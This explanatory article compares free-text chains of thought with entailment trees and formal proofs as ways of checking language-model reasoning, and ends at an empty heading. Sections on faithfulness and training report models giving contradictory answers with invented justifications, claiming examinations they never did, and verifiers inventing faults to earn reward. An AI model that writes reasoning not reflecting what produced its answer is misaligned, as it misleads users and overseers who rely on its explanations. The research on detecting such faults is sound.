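# Proof trees and free-text chains of thought as explanations of language model reasoning: do checkable proofs reduce hidden errors?

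## What counts as an explanation, a proof and a hidden error

People use language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to answer questions in science, medicine, law and mathematics. A model can explain its answer, most commonly with a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text written before the answer or together with it. A chain of thought with no fixed format is called free text. A model can also structure its reasoning by stating each premise and inference separately, so that a person or a program can check them one at a time. Researchers disagree about whether this structure makes mistakes easier to notice, and about what a reader learns when an explanation passes every check.

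Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "explanation". *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for the line of reasoning that leads from known facts to an answer, while *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an account of why and how the model produced its output. A good textbook could supply the first kind of explanation but not the second, which concerns a particular model on a particular occasion.

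A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the user's question and whatever it has already written. A program picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the calculation starts again. Training can make true sentences and sensible inferences more probable, but this basic loop has no separate step that looks up a fact or tests an inference. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but one written before may have, because the model calculates the answer from text that includes the explanation. Anything else in the question or in what the model learned during training may also influence the answer.

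### One argument in two forms

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, describe a question-answering system that backs its answers with trees of sentences. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about where light must shine for quartz to produce rainbows, and the system picked "through any of its sides". Cut down to its core, the supporting argument reads like this in prose:

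> Quartz can split light into colours, because a prism can do that and a quartz is a kind of prism.

The same argument as a tree:

```
A quartz can split light into colours.       (conclusion)
├── A prism can split light into colours.    (premise)
└── A quartz is a kind of prism.             (premise)
```

A premise is a sentence that an argument relies on but does not support. In a proof tree, the conclusion is at the root, the premises are at the leaves, and each branching is one inference. The logician Gerhard Gentzen wrote formal proofs in this shape in the 1930s. An entailment tree is a proof tree written in plain language, in which the children of each node together entail it. Tafjord and colleagues call their trees proofs, but add that the word is approximate, since a plain-language tree lacks the guarantees of a formal proof.

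The full quartz tree is one step deeper than the version above. Its intermediate conclusion, that a rainbow is produced when light shines through a prism, is inferred from two leaves: a rainbow contains all the colours of visible light, and a prism can split light into colours. Combining this conclusion with the third leaf, the claim about quartz, gives the answer. A reader can check the tree without holding the whole argument in mind, by making five separate judgements: whether each of the three leaves is true and whether each of the two inferences holds.

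Prose can carry exactly the same content, and for an argument this short it is no harder to read. In a longer argument, the reader has to work out which sentences are premises and which sentences support which before checking any of them. Many sentences in a chain of thought make no claim to check, because they announce a plan or organise the text. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool for finding errors in chains of thought. Because of these difficulties, the tool first has a model classify the steps and link each one to its premises. In that case a second process reconstructs the tree, and it may make mistakes in doing so.

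### True premises and valid steps

An argument is valid, in the definition given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Write P for "is a prism", S for "can split light" and Q for "is a quartz". If one takes the quartz sentences as general claims, the argument has the form

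∀x (P(x) → S(x)), ∀x (Q(x) → P(x)), therefore ∀x (Q(x) → S(x)).

In words, every P is S and every Q is P, so every Q is S. This form is valid because no substitution for the letters makes both premises true and the conclusion false. The encyclopedia's example is valid even though its premises, that all toasters are made of gold and that all things made of gold travel in time, are false.

The quartz step is valid, but its second premise is false. Quartz is a mineral, silicon dioxide, whereas a prism in optics is a transparent body with flat polished faces, at least one of them at an angle, that bends light. Plenty of quartz is milky or opaque. A well-formed quartz crystal does have the shape that geometers call a prism, but not every geometric prism is an optical one. The conclusion is still true if read generously, because a suitably cut piece of clear quartz will split light. A bad argument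 can have a true conclusion, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that the explanation given with it is sound.

The double meaning of "prism" causes a further difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, an argument is valid only if its terms mean the same in the premises and the conclusion. If "prism" means the optical device throughout, the step is valid but the second premise is false of most quartz. If it means the device in one premise and the geometric shape in the other, both premises look acceptable but the step is invalid. In plain language, a reader can therefore record the same flaw as a false premise or as an invalid step, depending on how they interpret the word. In a formal language, a symbol keeps its meaning throughout, so whoever or whatever translates the sentence has to choose between these readings.

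A small change to the example gives true premises with an invalid step:

> Anything that splits light as a prism does is transparent. Clear quartz is transparent. So clear quartz splits light as a prism does.

Here a reader may agree with all three sentences without noticing that the third does not follow from the first two. Replacing "clear quartz" with "a flat window pane" exposes the error, since a pane is transparent but does not throw a rainbow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument of the same form, which concludes that the Earth is a basketball because both are round.

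### Entailment in logic and in everyday language

Entailment is the relation between premises and a conclusion that one must accept if one accepts the premises. People differ on how strong that "must" is. For logicians, it has no exceptions and, on most accounts, depends only on the argument's form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to define this precisely. In the first, an argument is valid if it has a proof, a sequence of small steps each allowed by a rule. In the second, it is valid if it has no counterexample, no interpretation of the sentences that makes the premises true and the conclusion untrue. Two kinds of program roughly correspond to these definitions. A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof step by step against the rules. A logic solver such as Z3 can look for a counterexample, and if it establishes that none exists, the inference is valid.

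Entailment trees use a looser standard. Dalvi and colleagues trained their annotators to accept a step if "a person would typically infer" its conclusion. Such inferences have exceptions. Tafjord and colleagues describe a tree that reasons from "seeds are often found inside fruits" and "a strawberry is a kind of fruit" to the conclusion that seeds are often found inside a strawberry. Most people would accept this step until they remembered that a strawberry's seeds are on the outside.

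It is hard to decide where to draw the line, and people asked for a plain yes or no draw it in different places. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, borrow three criteria from philosophers who study everyday argument. A premise is relevant if its truth makes a difference to the truth of the conclusion. For example, the fact that birds have wings is much more relevant to whether birds can fly than the fact that the earth has oxygen. A premise is acceptable if it is true, or at least if both parties to the argument grant it. The premises are sufficient if together they provide all the grounds that make it reasonable to believe the conclusion. What counts as enough depends on the subject and the occasion. By these criteria, the quartz argument does well on relevance and poorly on acceptability.

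Under strict entailment, true leaves and valid steps guarantee a true root, however tall the tree. The looser standard of typical inference does not guarantee this, and errors become more likely as steps are added. If each of ten consecutive steps held independently in 95% of cases, the whole chain would hold in only about 60%.

### Grounding, and what a checker checks

Logic alone cannot establish whether quartz is a prism. That requires grounding, which means tying a premise to a source outside the model, such as a document or a curated list of facts. Dalvi and colleagues drew most of the leaves of their trees from a corpus of school-level science sentences. Entailer instead keeps a premise if the model answers "yes" when asked whether the premise is true. Tafjord and colleagues call this the model's belief and say that such beliefs may be wrong. This test does not ground the premise, because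 the answer comes from the model itself. Grounding can also fail, because the source may be mistaken or may use "prism" in another sense.

A checker is anything that accepts or rejects part of an explanation, whether a person, a second language model or logic software. Checkers differ in what they can detect, so *When the Chain Breaks* compares factual claims with retrieved documents and passes logical steps to Z3. A logic solver that receives the quartz argument as formulas will correctly accept the inference without any information about minerals.

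### Faithfulness

In a corrected version of the argument, a cutter has ground a piece of clear quartz into a wedge with polished faces, so the piece is an optical prism of the kind that splits light, and it follows that the piece can split light. The premises are true and the step is valid. But suppose the user's question included the remark "I'm fairly sure the answer is yes", and the model would have answered "no" without it. The argument is still sound, but it had no part in producing the answer.

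An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. For Barez and colleagues, this means that the steps must causally affect the answer, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning given, and the explanation must include every critical cause. A step has no effect if replacing it with its negation would leave the answer unchanged. The explanation need not record every calculation inside the network. In the example Barez and colleagues give, a prompt describes a right-angled triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres and includes the false hint that these add up to 32. A model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint.

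An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect. If a model really used the false premise that quartz is a kind of prism to reach its answer, an explanation that includes that premise is faithful. It is also more useful for finding out what is wrong with the model than a correct but unfaithful explanation. Barez and colleagues list sound reasoning among the things one may want from a chain of thought, but they do not strictly require it, because the model may itself reason badly.

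Older papers can use "faithful" differently. Tafjord and colleagues call a chain "faithful" if the answer follows from it, which is close to validity. They call it "truthful" if it matches the model's own beliefs, so a truthful chain may contain falsehoods.

### Ease of checking and hidden errors

Ease of checking is how little time and skill a reader needs to find out whether an explanation's premises are true and its steps valid. It depends on both the explanation and the reader. A proof assistant can easily check a thousand-line formal proof that most people would find almost unreadable. A paragraph about quartz is easy for a mineralogist to check, but a logic solver can't use it until it is translated into a formal language.

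A hidden error, which some writers call a covert error, is a false premise or an invalid step that a reader of the explanation is likely to miss. Whether an error is hidden also depends on the reader. Someone who hasn't studied prisms since school may well accept "A quartz is a kind of prism", but a mineralogist would detect the error, and so would a program that compares sentences with a good reference work. However, the mineralogist may accept the argument from transparency because they know that clear quartz can split light, whereas a solver with a correct translation will find the counterexample. An expert who reads for ten seconds may also miss an error that they would find in an hour.

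Omissions are an awkward case. "Quartz can split light, because a prism can" is invalid as written because it leaves out the doubtful premise, but a cooperative reader supplies that premise without asking whether it is true. In a tree, the same omission leaves a branching with a single leaf, which a reader may or may not notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed chains of thought, treats omission as a separate kind of flaw from contradiction and invented content, and asks both people and models what is wrong.

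An unfaithful explanation need not contain a hidden error. The argument about the wedge of quartz, for example, has none, and a reader who checked every line would find no mistakes.

### Four positions

Defenders of free text say that prose suits any subject and that a chain of thought can be useful to readers without being a proof. Advocates of entailment trees want the reasoning written in plain sentences with explicit links, so that a person can accept or reject each premise and each step. Others would let the model write prose and use a logic solver to test a translation of it. Advocates of formal proof want the model to write in the language of a proof assistant, whose small core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules.

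Which of them is right depends in part on model size, since a larger model may make fewer mistakes but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. It also depends on how many errors a checker misses, because a valid step can rest on a false premise and a formula can differ in meaning from the sentence it is meant to represent. Another open question is whether a valid proof shows how the model reached its answer or only that the answer could be reached that way. The arguments that structure helps human readers all assume that people catch more errors in a tree or a proof than in a paragraph, which only experiments with readers can settle.

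## The case against free-text chains of thought

Critics of free-text chains of thought argue that nothing in how a language model generates text ensures that each step is true or follows from earlier steps. The usual way of training models to reason does little to prevent such errors, because it rewards correct answers without checking the steps. Readers who see a correct answer after a fluent argument have little reason to look for errors in the steps.

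### How a mistake spreads

The probability that a model gives to a whole response is a product with one factor for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the question, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the first tokens of the response. No factor measures truth or validity, so the sentence "A quartz is a kind of prism" may be probable only because textbooks contain many sentences with the same structure.

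The first token, y₁, appears in every later factor. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation, since a model cannot take back a token and an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it. A model that has written that quartz is a kind of prism may then reason correctly from that sentence, and a reader who checks only the later steps will find no error.

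An earlier mistake can also make new ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of English words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at the hundredth turn still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

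The exceptions were thinking models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they respond. The ones that Sinha and colleagues tested were just as accurate when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, possibly because the history contained only their earlier answers and not the reasoning behind them. A single chain of thought does include the earlier reasoning, so the result does not show that thinking models are unaffected by earlier mistakes in the same chain.

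### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose each step in a chain has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 steps of a 20-step chain are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About a third of such chains would therefore contain at least one mistake.

If each step has a chance p of being right, a chain of t steps has a chance pᵗ of containing no errors. This chance falls to one half at t = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 34 steps for p = 98% and 69 steps for p = 99%. Sinha and colleagues, who use this formula, also see grounds for optimism in it, since halving the error rate doubles the length of chain that a model can manage. They warn that the formula assumes, for simplicity, that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never corrects itself. A 2023 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions.

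Errors at different steps are unlikely to be independent, partly because some questions are harder than others. If a model got every step right on half of all questions and 96% of steps right on the other half, it would still average 98% per step, but about 72% of its 20-step chains would have no errors.

Mistakes also come in clusters. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a simple model in which the chance of failure at a step is a base rate plus a constant c times the sum of the failure chances at all earlier steps. The paper offers the model as an intuition and does not fit it to data. For example, if the base rate is 2% and each earlier mistake adds five percentage points to the risk at every later step, the expected number of mistakes in 20 steps rises from 0.4 to about 0.66. The share of faultless chains stays at 67%, because the added risk begins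 only after a first mistake. The remaining third average about two mistakes per chain instead of 1.2.

The assumption that models never correct themselves is worse still. A model can't delete a bad line, but it can write that the line was wrong and start again from an earlier point. The formula counts such a chain as a failure even if the model's final argument is sound. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that the thinking version of GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 numbers in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. Without self-correction, this would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. Addition is easy, but the result shows that long chains need not fail. Backtracking does make more work for the reader, who has to figure out which of the abandoned lines the answer still depends on.

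### What training rewards

Developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of response that earn a reward. For mathematics, the reward usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known solution. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that a model can get the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. They add that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

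*ContextRL* (2026) describes a model answering a multiple-choice physics question about pairs of magnets. In the first pair, two south poles faced each other, but the model mistook one for a north pole and wrongly concluded that the magnets attract. It still picked the correct option, so a reward based on the answer would have strengthened the faulty reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a serious defence of rewarding only the final answer. Let α be the probability that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and β the probability that a flawed chain does. If α is greater than β, correct chains receive more reward on average, so training should make them more common even though nobody inspects the steps. Wen and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of a common training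 algorithm that compares each response with other attempts at the same problem. If c is the share of correct chains and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage of a correct chain is (1 − c)(α − β)/σ, and that of a flawed chain is −c(α − β)/σ. They also compared a trained model with the model it started from, counting a success only when another language model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. The trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

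The proof shows that training favours correct chains on average. If correct chains earn a reward 90% of the time (α), flawed chains earn one 30% of the time (β), and half the chains are correct, a quarter of the rewarded chains are still flawed. The advantage of correct chains also shrinks as β approaches α. A mistake that never changes the answer, such as skipping a check that would have succeeded, doesn't affect the reward, so training on answers does not discourage it.

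In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by rewarding correct final answers, then gave it 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. It found a sound solution to only 26.7% of the problems, about 31 percentage points below the share for which it found the right answer. When they instead rewarded solutions according to a marking scheme for each problem, the share with a sound solution rose to 62.6%.

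Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to grade whole proofs, and met the same difficulty again. A verifier rewarded for giving a bad proof the correct low mark could invent faults to justify the mark. They therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real. Both remedies leave the reasoning in prose and change only the reward, so this part of the critics' case applies more to a training method than to free text itself.

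### Wrong steps behind right answers

Researchers find a few kinds of errors in chains of thought. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives some clear examples. It tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on artificial puzzles that each listed facts and rules about animals or people and asked whether a statement was true. The prompt included solved examples with their reasoning, so the model wrote a chain of thought before its answer.

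The most common fault was an invented premise. In one puzzle, the statement was that the bear likes the cow, and the model wrongly listed this as one of the puzzle's facts. The statement does follow from the facts, but in two steps that the model skipped. The dog is young and blue, so it likes the bear, and the bear likes the cow if someone blue likes the bear.

An inference can be invalid even when its premises are correct. One puzzle gave "Erin is nice" as a fact and asked whether the statement "Erin is not nice" was true or false. The last step of the model's chain went from "Erin is rough" and "rough things are quiet" to the conclusion that the statement is false. That answer is right given the fact that Erin is nice, but it doesn't follow from the premises the model used.

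Other chains leave out a step. In one example, the prompt stated that Charlie is green and that anything nice and green is white, and the model concluded that Charlie is white. It never established that Charlie is nice, although it could have done so using another rule. The omission was serious because the question was whether Charlie is nice, so the chain assumed what it was supposed to prove.

Two mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose a chain calculates the price of six tickets at £15 each with £10 off the total. It gives 6 × 15 as 80 and then leaves out the discount, so it reaches the correct price of £80. A single mistake can leave the final answer correct too. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that finds x = −5 instead of 5 in a problem that asks only for the absolute value of x.

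Kazemi and colleagues took 50 of the harder puzzles, with proofs of up to five inferences, that the model had answered correctly, and read its reasoning by hand. Only 28% of the chains were correct, and 48% contained invented facts or rules. Bad reasoning could easily lead to the right answer, because there were only two possible answers and statements containing the word "not" were mostly false. The sample is small, and is compatible with a true rate of correct chains from about 17% to 42%. Kazemi and colleagues' own method, which works backwards from the statement to the facts, mostly produced correct chains.

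PaLM is now several generations old, but newer models make the same sort of mistake. Mang and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 32 mathematics problems. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are not typical, because the researchers had chosen problems that their small model had solved only by flawed reasoning.

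*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models' proofs of conclusions that are certain to be right. Each of its 900 problems gives a list of premises and a conclusion that follows from them, and asks for as many different proofs as possible. A language model translates each proof into formal logic, and Prover9, a program that searches for proofs, checks every step. The verdicts on whole proofs agreed with those of human experts about 95% of the time. Of the proofs that Gemini 3 Pro offered, 90% were valid, compared with just under 10% for GPT-5.1, which was run as a general model rather than a reasoning model. Asking for many proofs probably encouraged models to pad their lists, so a user who asks for one proof should get a valid one more often.

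Most of the failures came from the reasoning, and few from misreading the premises. The most notable faults were conclusions that did not follow and steps that cited relevant premises but not enough of them. In one proof by the model QwQ-32B, a step goes from two premises, abbreviated to "Operational" and "Dispensers", to the conclusion "Controlled". The proof never cites the rule that connects them, though the problem includes it. Prover9 rejected the step, but language models acting as judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues also found models making up intermediate results when they could not find a real route to the conclusion. Such inventions can look much like the careless omission of an available rule, which is how a lenient reader might see the QwQ-32B step.

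### Coherent arguments for contradictory answers

All these faults are in the premises and steps, where a careful enough reader could find them. Faithfulness is harder to judge, because a chain can look reasonable throughout and still leave out what produced the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by asking the same question in two opposite ways.

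The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", on topics such as book lengths, film release dates and the positions of towns. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other. They favoured obscure items and used a language model to filter out ambiguous questions. They asked each of 15 models every question ten times, in separate conversations, and requested step-by-step reasoning. Earlier experiments had planted misleading hints in the prompt, but these questions contained none.

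Some models gave the same answer to a comparison question and its reverse, with a plausible argument each time. When asked whether the novel *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually said yes, giving *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages and *House of Leaves* about 700. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it said yes again, but now gave *The Great Hunt* about 600 pages. Other models changed the argument. When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

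Arcuschin and colleagues called a pair unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Across all questions of that type, the model had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points. The correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that leaning. By this test, 13% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on thinking length. A much higher limit raised Sonnet's rate to 0.25%. The model had often declined to answer for lack of information under the low limit, but sometimes invented a reason to say yes or no under the higher one.

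The high rates are hard to dismiss, since GPT-4o-mini's barely changed when the researchers varied the randomness of the responses or let the model answer "N/A". The lowest rates are less certain. A human check suggested that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering. That is several times the best models' failure rate, so ambiguity might explain some of their failures.

The contradictions can also be interpreted in more than one way. If the hemisphere argument had decided the first answer, it should have led to a yes when the question was reversed. The general leaning towards no seems to have played a part, but it does not appear in either chain. The page counts are less clear. The change of wording may have led the model to retrieve a different number and use it exactly as stated, in which case the chain would contain a false premise but be faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues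 accept this possibility, but reply that across eight models, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs. They could also partly predict one model's leaning from its internal state before it began to reason. They describe their test as behavioural, which means it can expose a mismatch but cannot show that the computation behind a consistent answer matches the text.

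In a second experiment, some steps were both wrong and unfaithful. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, and searched the solutions with correct final answers for steps that were plainly illogical but presented as sound. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that, "after careful examination of the constraints", no larger n works. The answer is right, but the response contains no such examination. In another solution, the same model assigned the value −2 to the sum 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which grows without limit. It still reached the correct answer, 17/21, possibly because a later error cancelled this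 one.

Thinking models took such shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often. The researchers reviewed the flagged responses by hand, so it is not in dispute that the steps are invalid. The claim that they are also unfaithful needs more support. Part of the evidence is that the strongest models classed their own steps as illogical when shown them in a new conversation. This suggests that the models could recognize the fault, but people also reread their work and find mistakes they made in good faith. The claim is more convincing for the "careful examination", because the text describes work that appears nowhere in the chain.

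## The case for entailment trees written in plain language

Advocates of entailment trees expect invented and missing premises to be easier to notice and repair in a tree than in a paragraph. Tafjord and colleagues illustrate the repair with an imagined conversation. A user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny, and the system answers yes, because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. The user replies that copper is not magnetic. The system adds this correction to its input and produces a new tree that supports the answer no.

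Formal logic separates premises from steps just as clearly, but advocates of plain-language trees avoid it because it is "brittle", as Weir and colleagues put it. A small mismatch in how two sentences are translated into logic can stop a proof that any reader would accept. With ordinary sentences, however, a person or a trained model has to judge whether each step holds.

### Trees written by people and by models

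In 2021, Dalvi and colleagues published EntailmentBank, the first collection of multi-step trees of this kind. Each of its 1,840 trees supports the correct answer to a school-level science question. Three trained student annotators wrote the trees, usually from the leaves up. An annotator picked facts from a list, wrote a conclusion that followed from two of them, combined it with another fact, and continued until the conclusion answered the question. Each step had to make a single inference, such as replacing "reflective object" with "mirror", and the tree had to include everything a young child would need to know. A second annotator reviewed the steps. The whole process took about 20 minutes per question.

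The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. (The paper's introduction gives 6.6 and 2.7, but its totals of 5,881 steps and 1,840 trees match the higher figures.) In *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, Gupta (2026) describes a typical tree, which concludes that human hunting can make sloths extinct. Two general facts about hunting and shrinking populations lead to the rule that hunting can drive animals to extinction. This rule and the fact that a sloth is an animal imply that hunting can make sloths extinct. The last step adds a fact about what humans do.

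Dalvi and colleagues then trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to write such trees for answers already marked as correct. When the model was given exactly the facts it needed, 35.3% of its trees matched the human tree in every respect. With irrelevant sentences mixed in, the figure was 25.6%. It fell to 2.9% when a search program retrieved the facts from the whole corpus, partly because the search found only two thirds of the facts needed.

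These scores underrate the model, since a question usually has more than one good tree. If the annotator went from three premises to the conclusion in one step and the model took two, the model got no credit for its steps. When the researchers read 50 of the trees written from the right facts, they judged 58% to be fully correct. The others contained real mistakes. For a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model chose the right leaves but concluded that a person outside can see the person in the dark room, which contradicts the answer the tree was meant to support.

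Progress since then has been slow by the original measure. Gupta's trained model, with 8 billion parameters, matched 37.9% of the human trees, while the best earlier system, from 2024, matched 40.3%. Models given only instructions and examples matched at most 29.7%. Gupta's trained model used exactly the right leaves in 95% of its trees but exactly the right steps in only 42%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded resemblance to the human tree added less than one percentage point. It made the trees better organised but did not make their intermediate conclusions more valid. The measure still penalises good trees with a different shape, and Gupta tested only small or inexpensive models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

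The writer of an EntailmentBank tree, whether a person or a model, already knows the correct answer and only has to justify it. A system that answers questions also has to deal with arguments for the wrong options, some of which will look convincing.

### Backward chaining in Entailer

Backward chaining starts from a conclusion and looks for premises that would support it, then treats each premise as a new conclusion in need of support. Tafjord and colleagues built Entailer around this method. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

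1. Entailer combines the question with each option to make a statement, or hypothesis, such as "A suit of armour conducts electricity".
2. A language model proposes a set of premises that together might entail the hypothesis. In the most thorough setting, it makes six proposals for the hypothesis at the root.
3. The program asks the same model whether each premise is true. It also asks whether the hypothesis would follow if the premises were true. Each reply gives a score between 0 and 1, based on the probability of the word "true".
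4. The program discards a proposal if any of these scores is below 0.5. It multiplies the scores of each remaining proposal together and keeps the proposal with the highest product.
5. The program repeats the process for each premise, down to a depth of three steps. It keeps the new branches only if they support the premise with more confidence than the model had when asked about it directly.
6. Entailer picks the option whose tree has the highest score.

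For a hypothesis H with premises p₁ and p₂, the score of the tree is

s(H) = s(p₁) × s(p₂) × s(step),

where s(p₁) is either the model's direct score for that premise or the score of the branches below it, whichever is higher.

In an example from Tafjord and colleagues, the model was unsure whether a suit of armour conducts electricity but confident that it is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. If the model scored the claim at 0.60 directly, the two premises at 0.97 and 0.98, and the inference from them at 0.96, the tree would score about 0.91, and the premises would have strengthened the claim. The model was already so sure that Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System that breaking this claim into premises could hardly raise its confidence, so the claim stays a leaf. The leaves are therefore the points at which the model's confidence stopped rising, which doesn't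 guarantee that they are true.

A model needs examples of bad steps to learn to judge steps, but EntailmentBank contains only good ones. Tafjord and colleagues therefore used an early version of Entailer to generate arguments for wrong answers. For example, it generated the argument that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers labelled 3,673 such arguments, judging whether each premise was true and, separately, whether the conclusion would follow from the premises. The rabbit argument has a false premise but a valid step, and a model trained on these labels can learn to distinguish false premises from invalid steps.

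Entailer answered 75.2% of the questions in one science test correctly, the same as when the model scored the options directly. On a second test, it got 75.4% right, compared with 74.1%. The trees therefore did not reduce accuracy, but they did not clearly improve it either, and each question took about six minutes. The trees did give people reasoning to inspect, and raters found that most of the conclusions clearly followed from their premises. The program picks the option with the best tree, so the tree influences the answer, but it does not show how the network arrived at the scores.

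Asking the model to check its own premises removes those that it writes but rejects when asked about them directly. It cannot remove a mistake that the model makes both times, which is why "A quartz is a kind of prism" survived. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the model's direct answer was right. A false premise caused a third of these errors. In one tree, Entailer concluded that plants in a desert grow closer together because a desert has little water and plants are forced closer together as water decreases. Another fifth of the questions were faulty.

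The remaining 47% were errors of reasoning. The most common was a premise that nearly repeated the conclusion, so the tree gave it no real support. Other steps reasoned in the wrong direction. In one tree, the conclusion that cooking requires a fire rested on the premises that cooking requires heat and that fire can be used to heat things. The strawberry with its seeds on the inside belongs to another group, in which a general rule was applied to an exception. These shares cover only the 51 questions where the trees did harm, so they do not describe Entailer's trees in general. Advocates can fairly point out that a reader who knows anything about deserts could find the bad sentence at once.

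### Leaves that must match a text

The obvious remedy for false premises is to stop relying on the model's opinion of them. Weir, Clark and Van Durme (2022), in *NELLIE*, describe a system that also works backwards from each option but accepts a tree only if its leaves follow from a corpus of about 9,000 science facts or from the question's own description of the situation. It has three ways to prove a hypothesis:

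- It can find a fact in the corpus that entails the hypothesis.
- It can have a language model write two premises that together entail the hypothesis, and then prove both of them.
- It can take one premise straight from the corpus, have the model write the other, and then prove only that one.

Trained classifiers check every entailment, including the match between a leaf and its source. A tree scores only as much as its weakest part.

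This condition makes the search much harder. A hypothesis may have many good proofs, but few of them use only premises that the corpus contains. Entailer considers at most a couple of dozen sets of premises for a question, whereas NELLIE has to consider hundreds or thousands. To make the model more likely to generate premises found in the corpus, NELLIE gives it sentence patterns common there, such as "… is a kind of …".

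NELLIE answered 71.4% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly. A version of Entailer based on a model of the same size scored 48.7%, and one almost four times as large scored 73.2%. The test suits NELLIE, because annotators had already shown that the correct answers follow from facts in its corpus. Still, the result shows that requiring a system to use outside sources need not reduce its accuracy much, at least when the sources cover the subject.

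NELLIE's main weakness is gaps in its corpus, because it can't use a true premise that nobody has written down. Among 136 questions that it got wrong, the most common cause was that it found no proof of the correct option. People can fix such failures by adding sentences to the corpus. When Weir, Clark and Van Durme added everyday facts, such as that a suit of armour is made of metal, accuracy on a different set of questions rose by 11 to 12 percentage points.

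A tree can contain an invalid step even when its leaves have sources. NELLIE's filters accepted an argument that planting a tree will harm an ecosystem. Its premises were that planting trees is a human activity and that human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem. Both premises are acceptable, but the conclusion does not follow. NELLIE can also match a premise to the wrong fact in the corpus. In an argument that cutting wood with a saw requires light, it matched the premise "saw requires light" to the fact "seeing requires light", apparently because "saw" is also the past tense of "see". A reader who trusted that source would be worse off than one who had no source. When the researchers read 50 trees for answers that NELLIE got right, they found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the others had an incomplete step.

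The requirement that every premise trace back to a source can also apply to prose. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes a method that divides a written answer into segments and works backwards from each one through the segments that support it. The method counts a segment as supported only if every premise it needs traces back to the context supplied with the question. In one of the paper's examples, a segment has a plausible set of premises but fails because one of them is unsupported.

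### How many steps are good enough?

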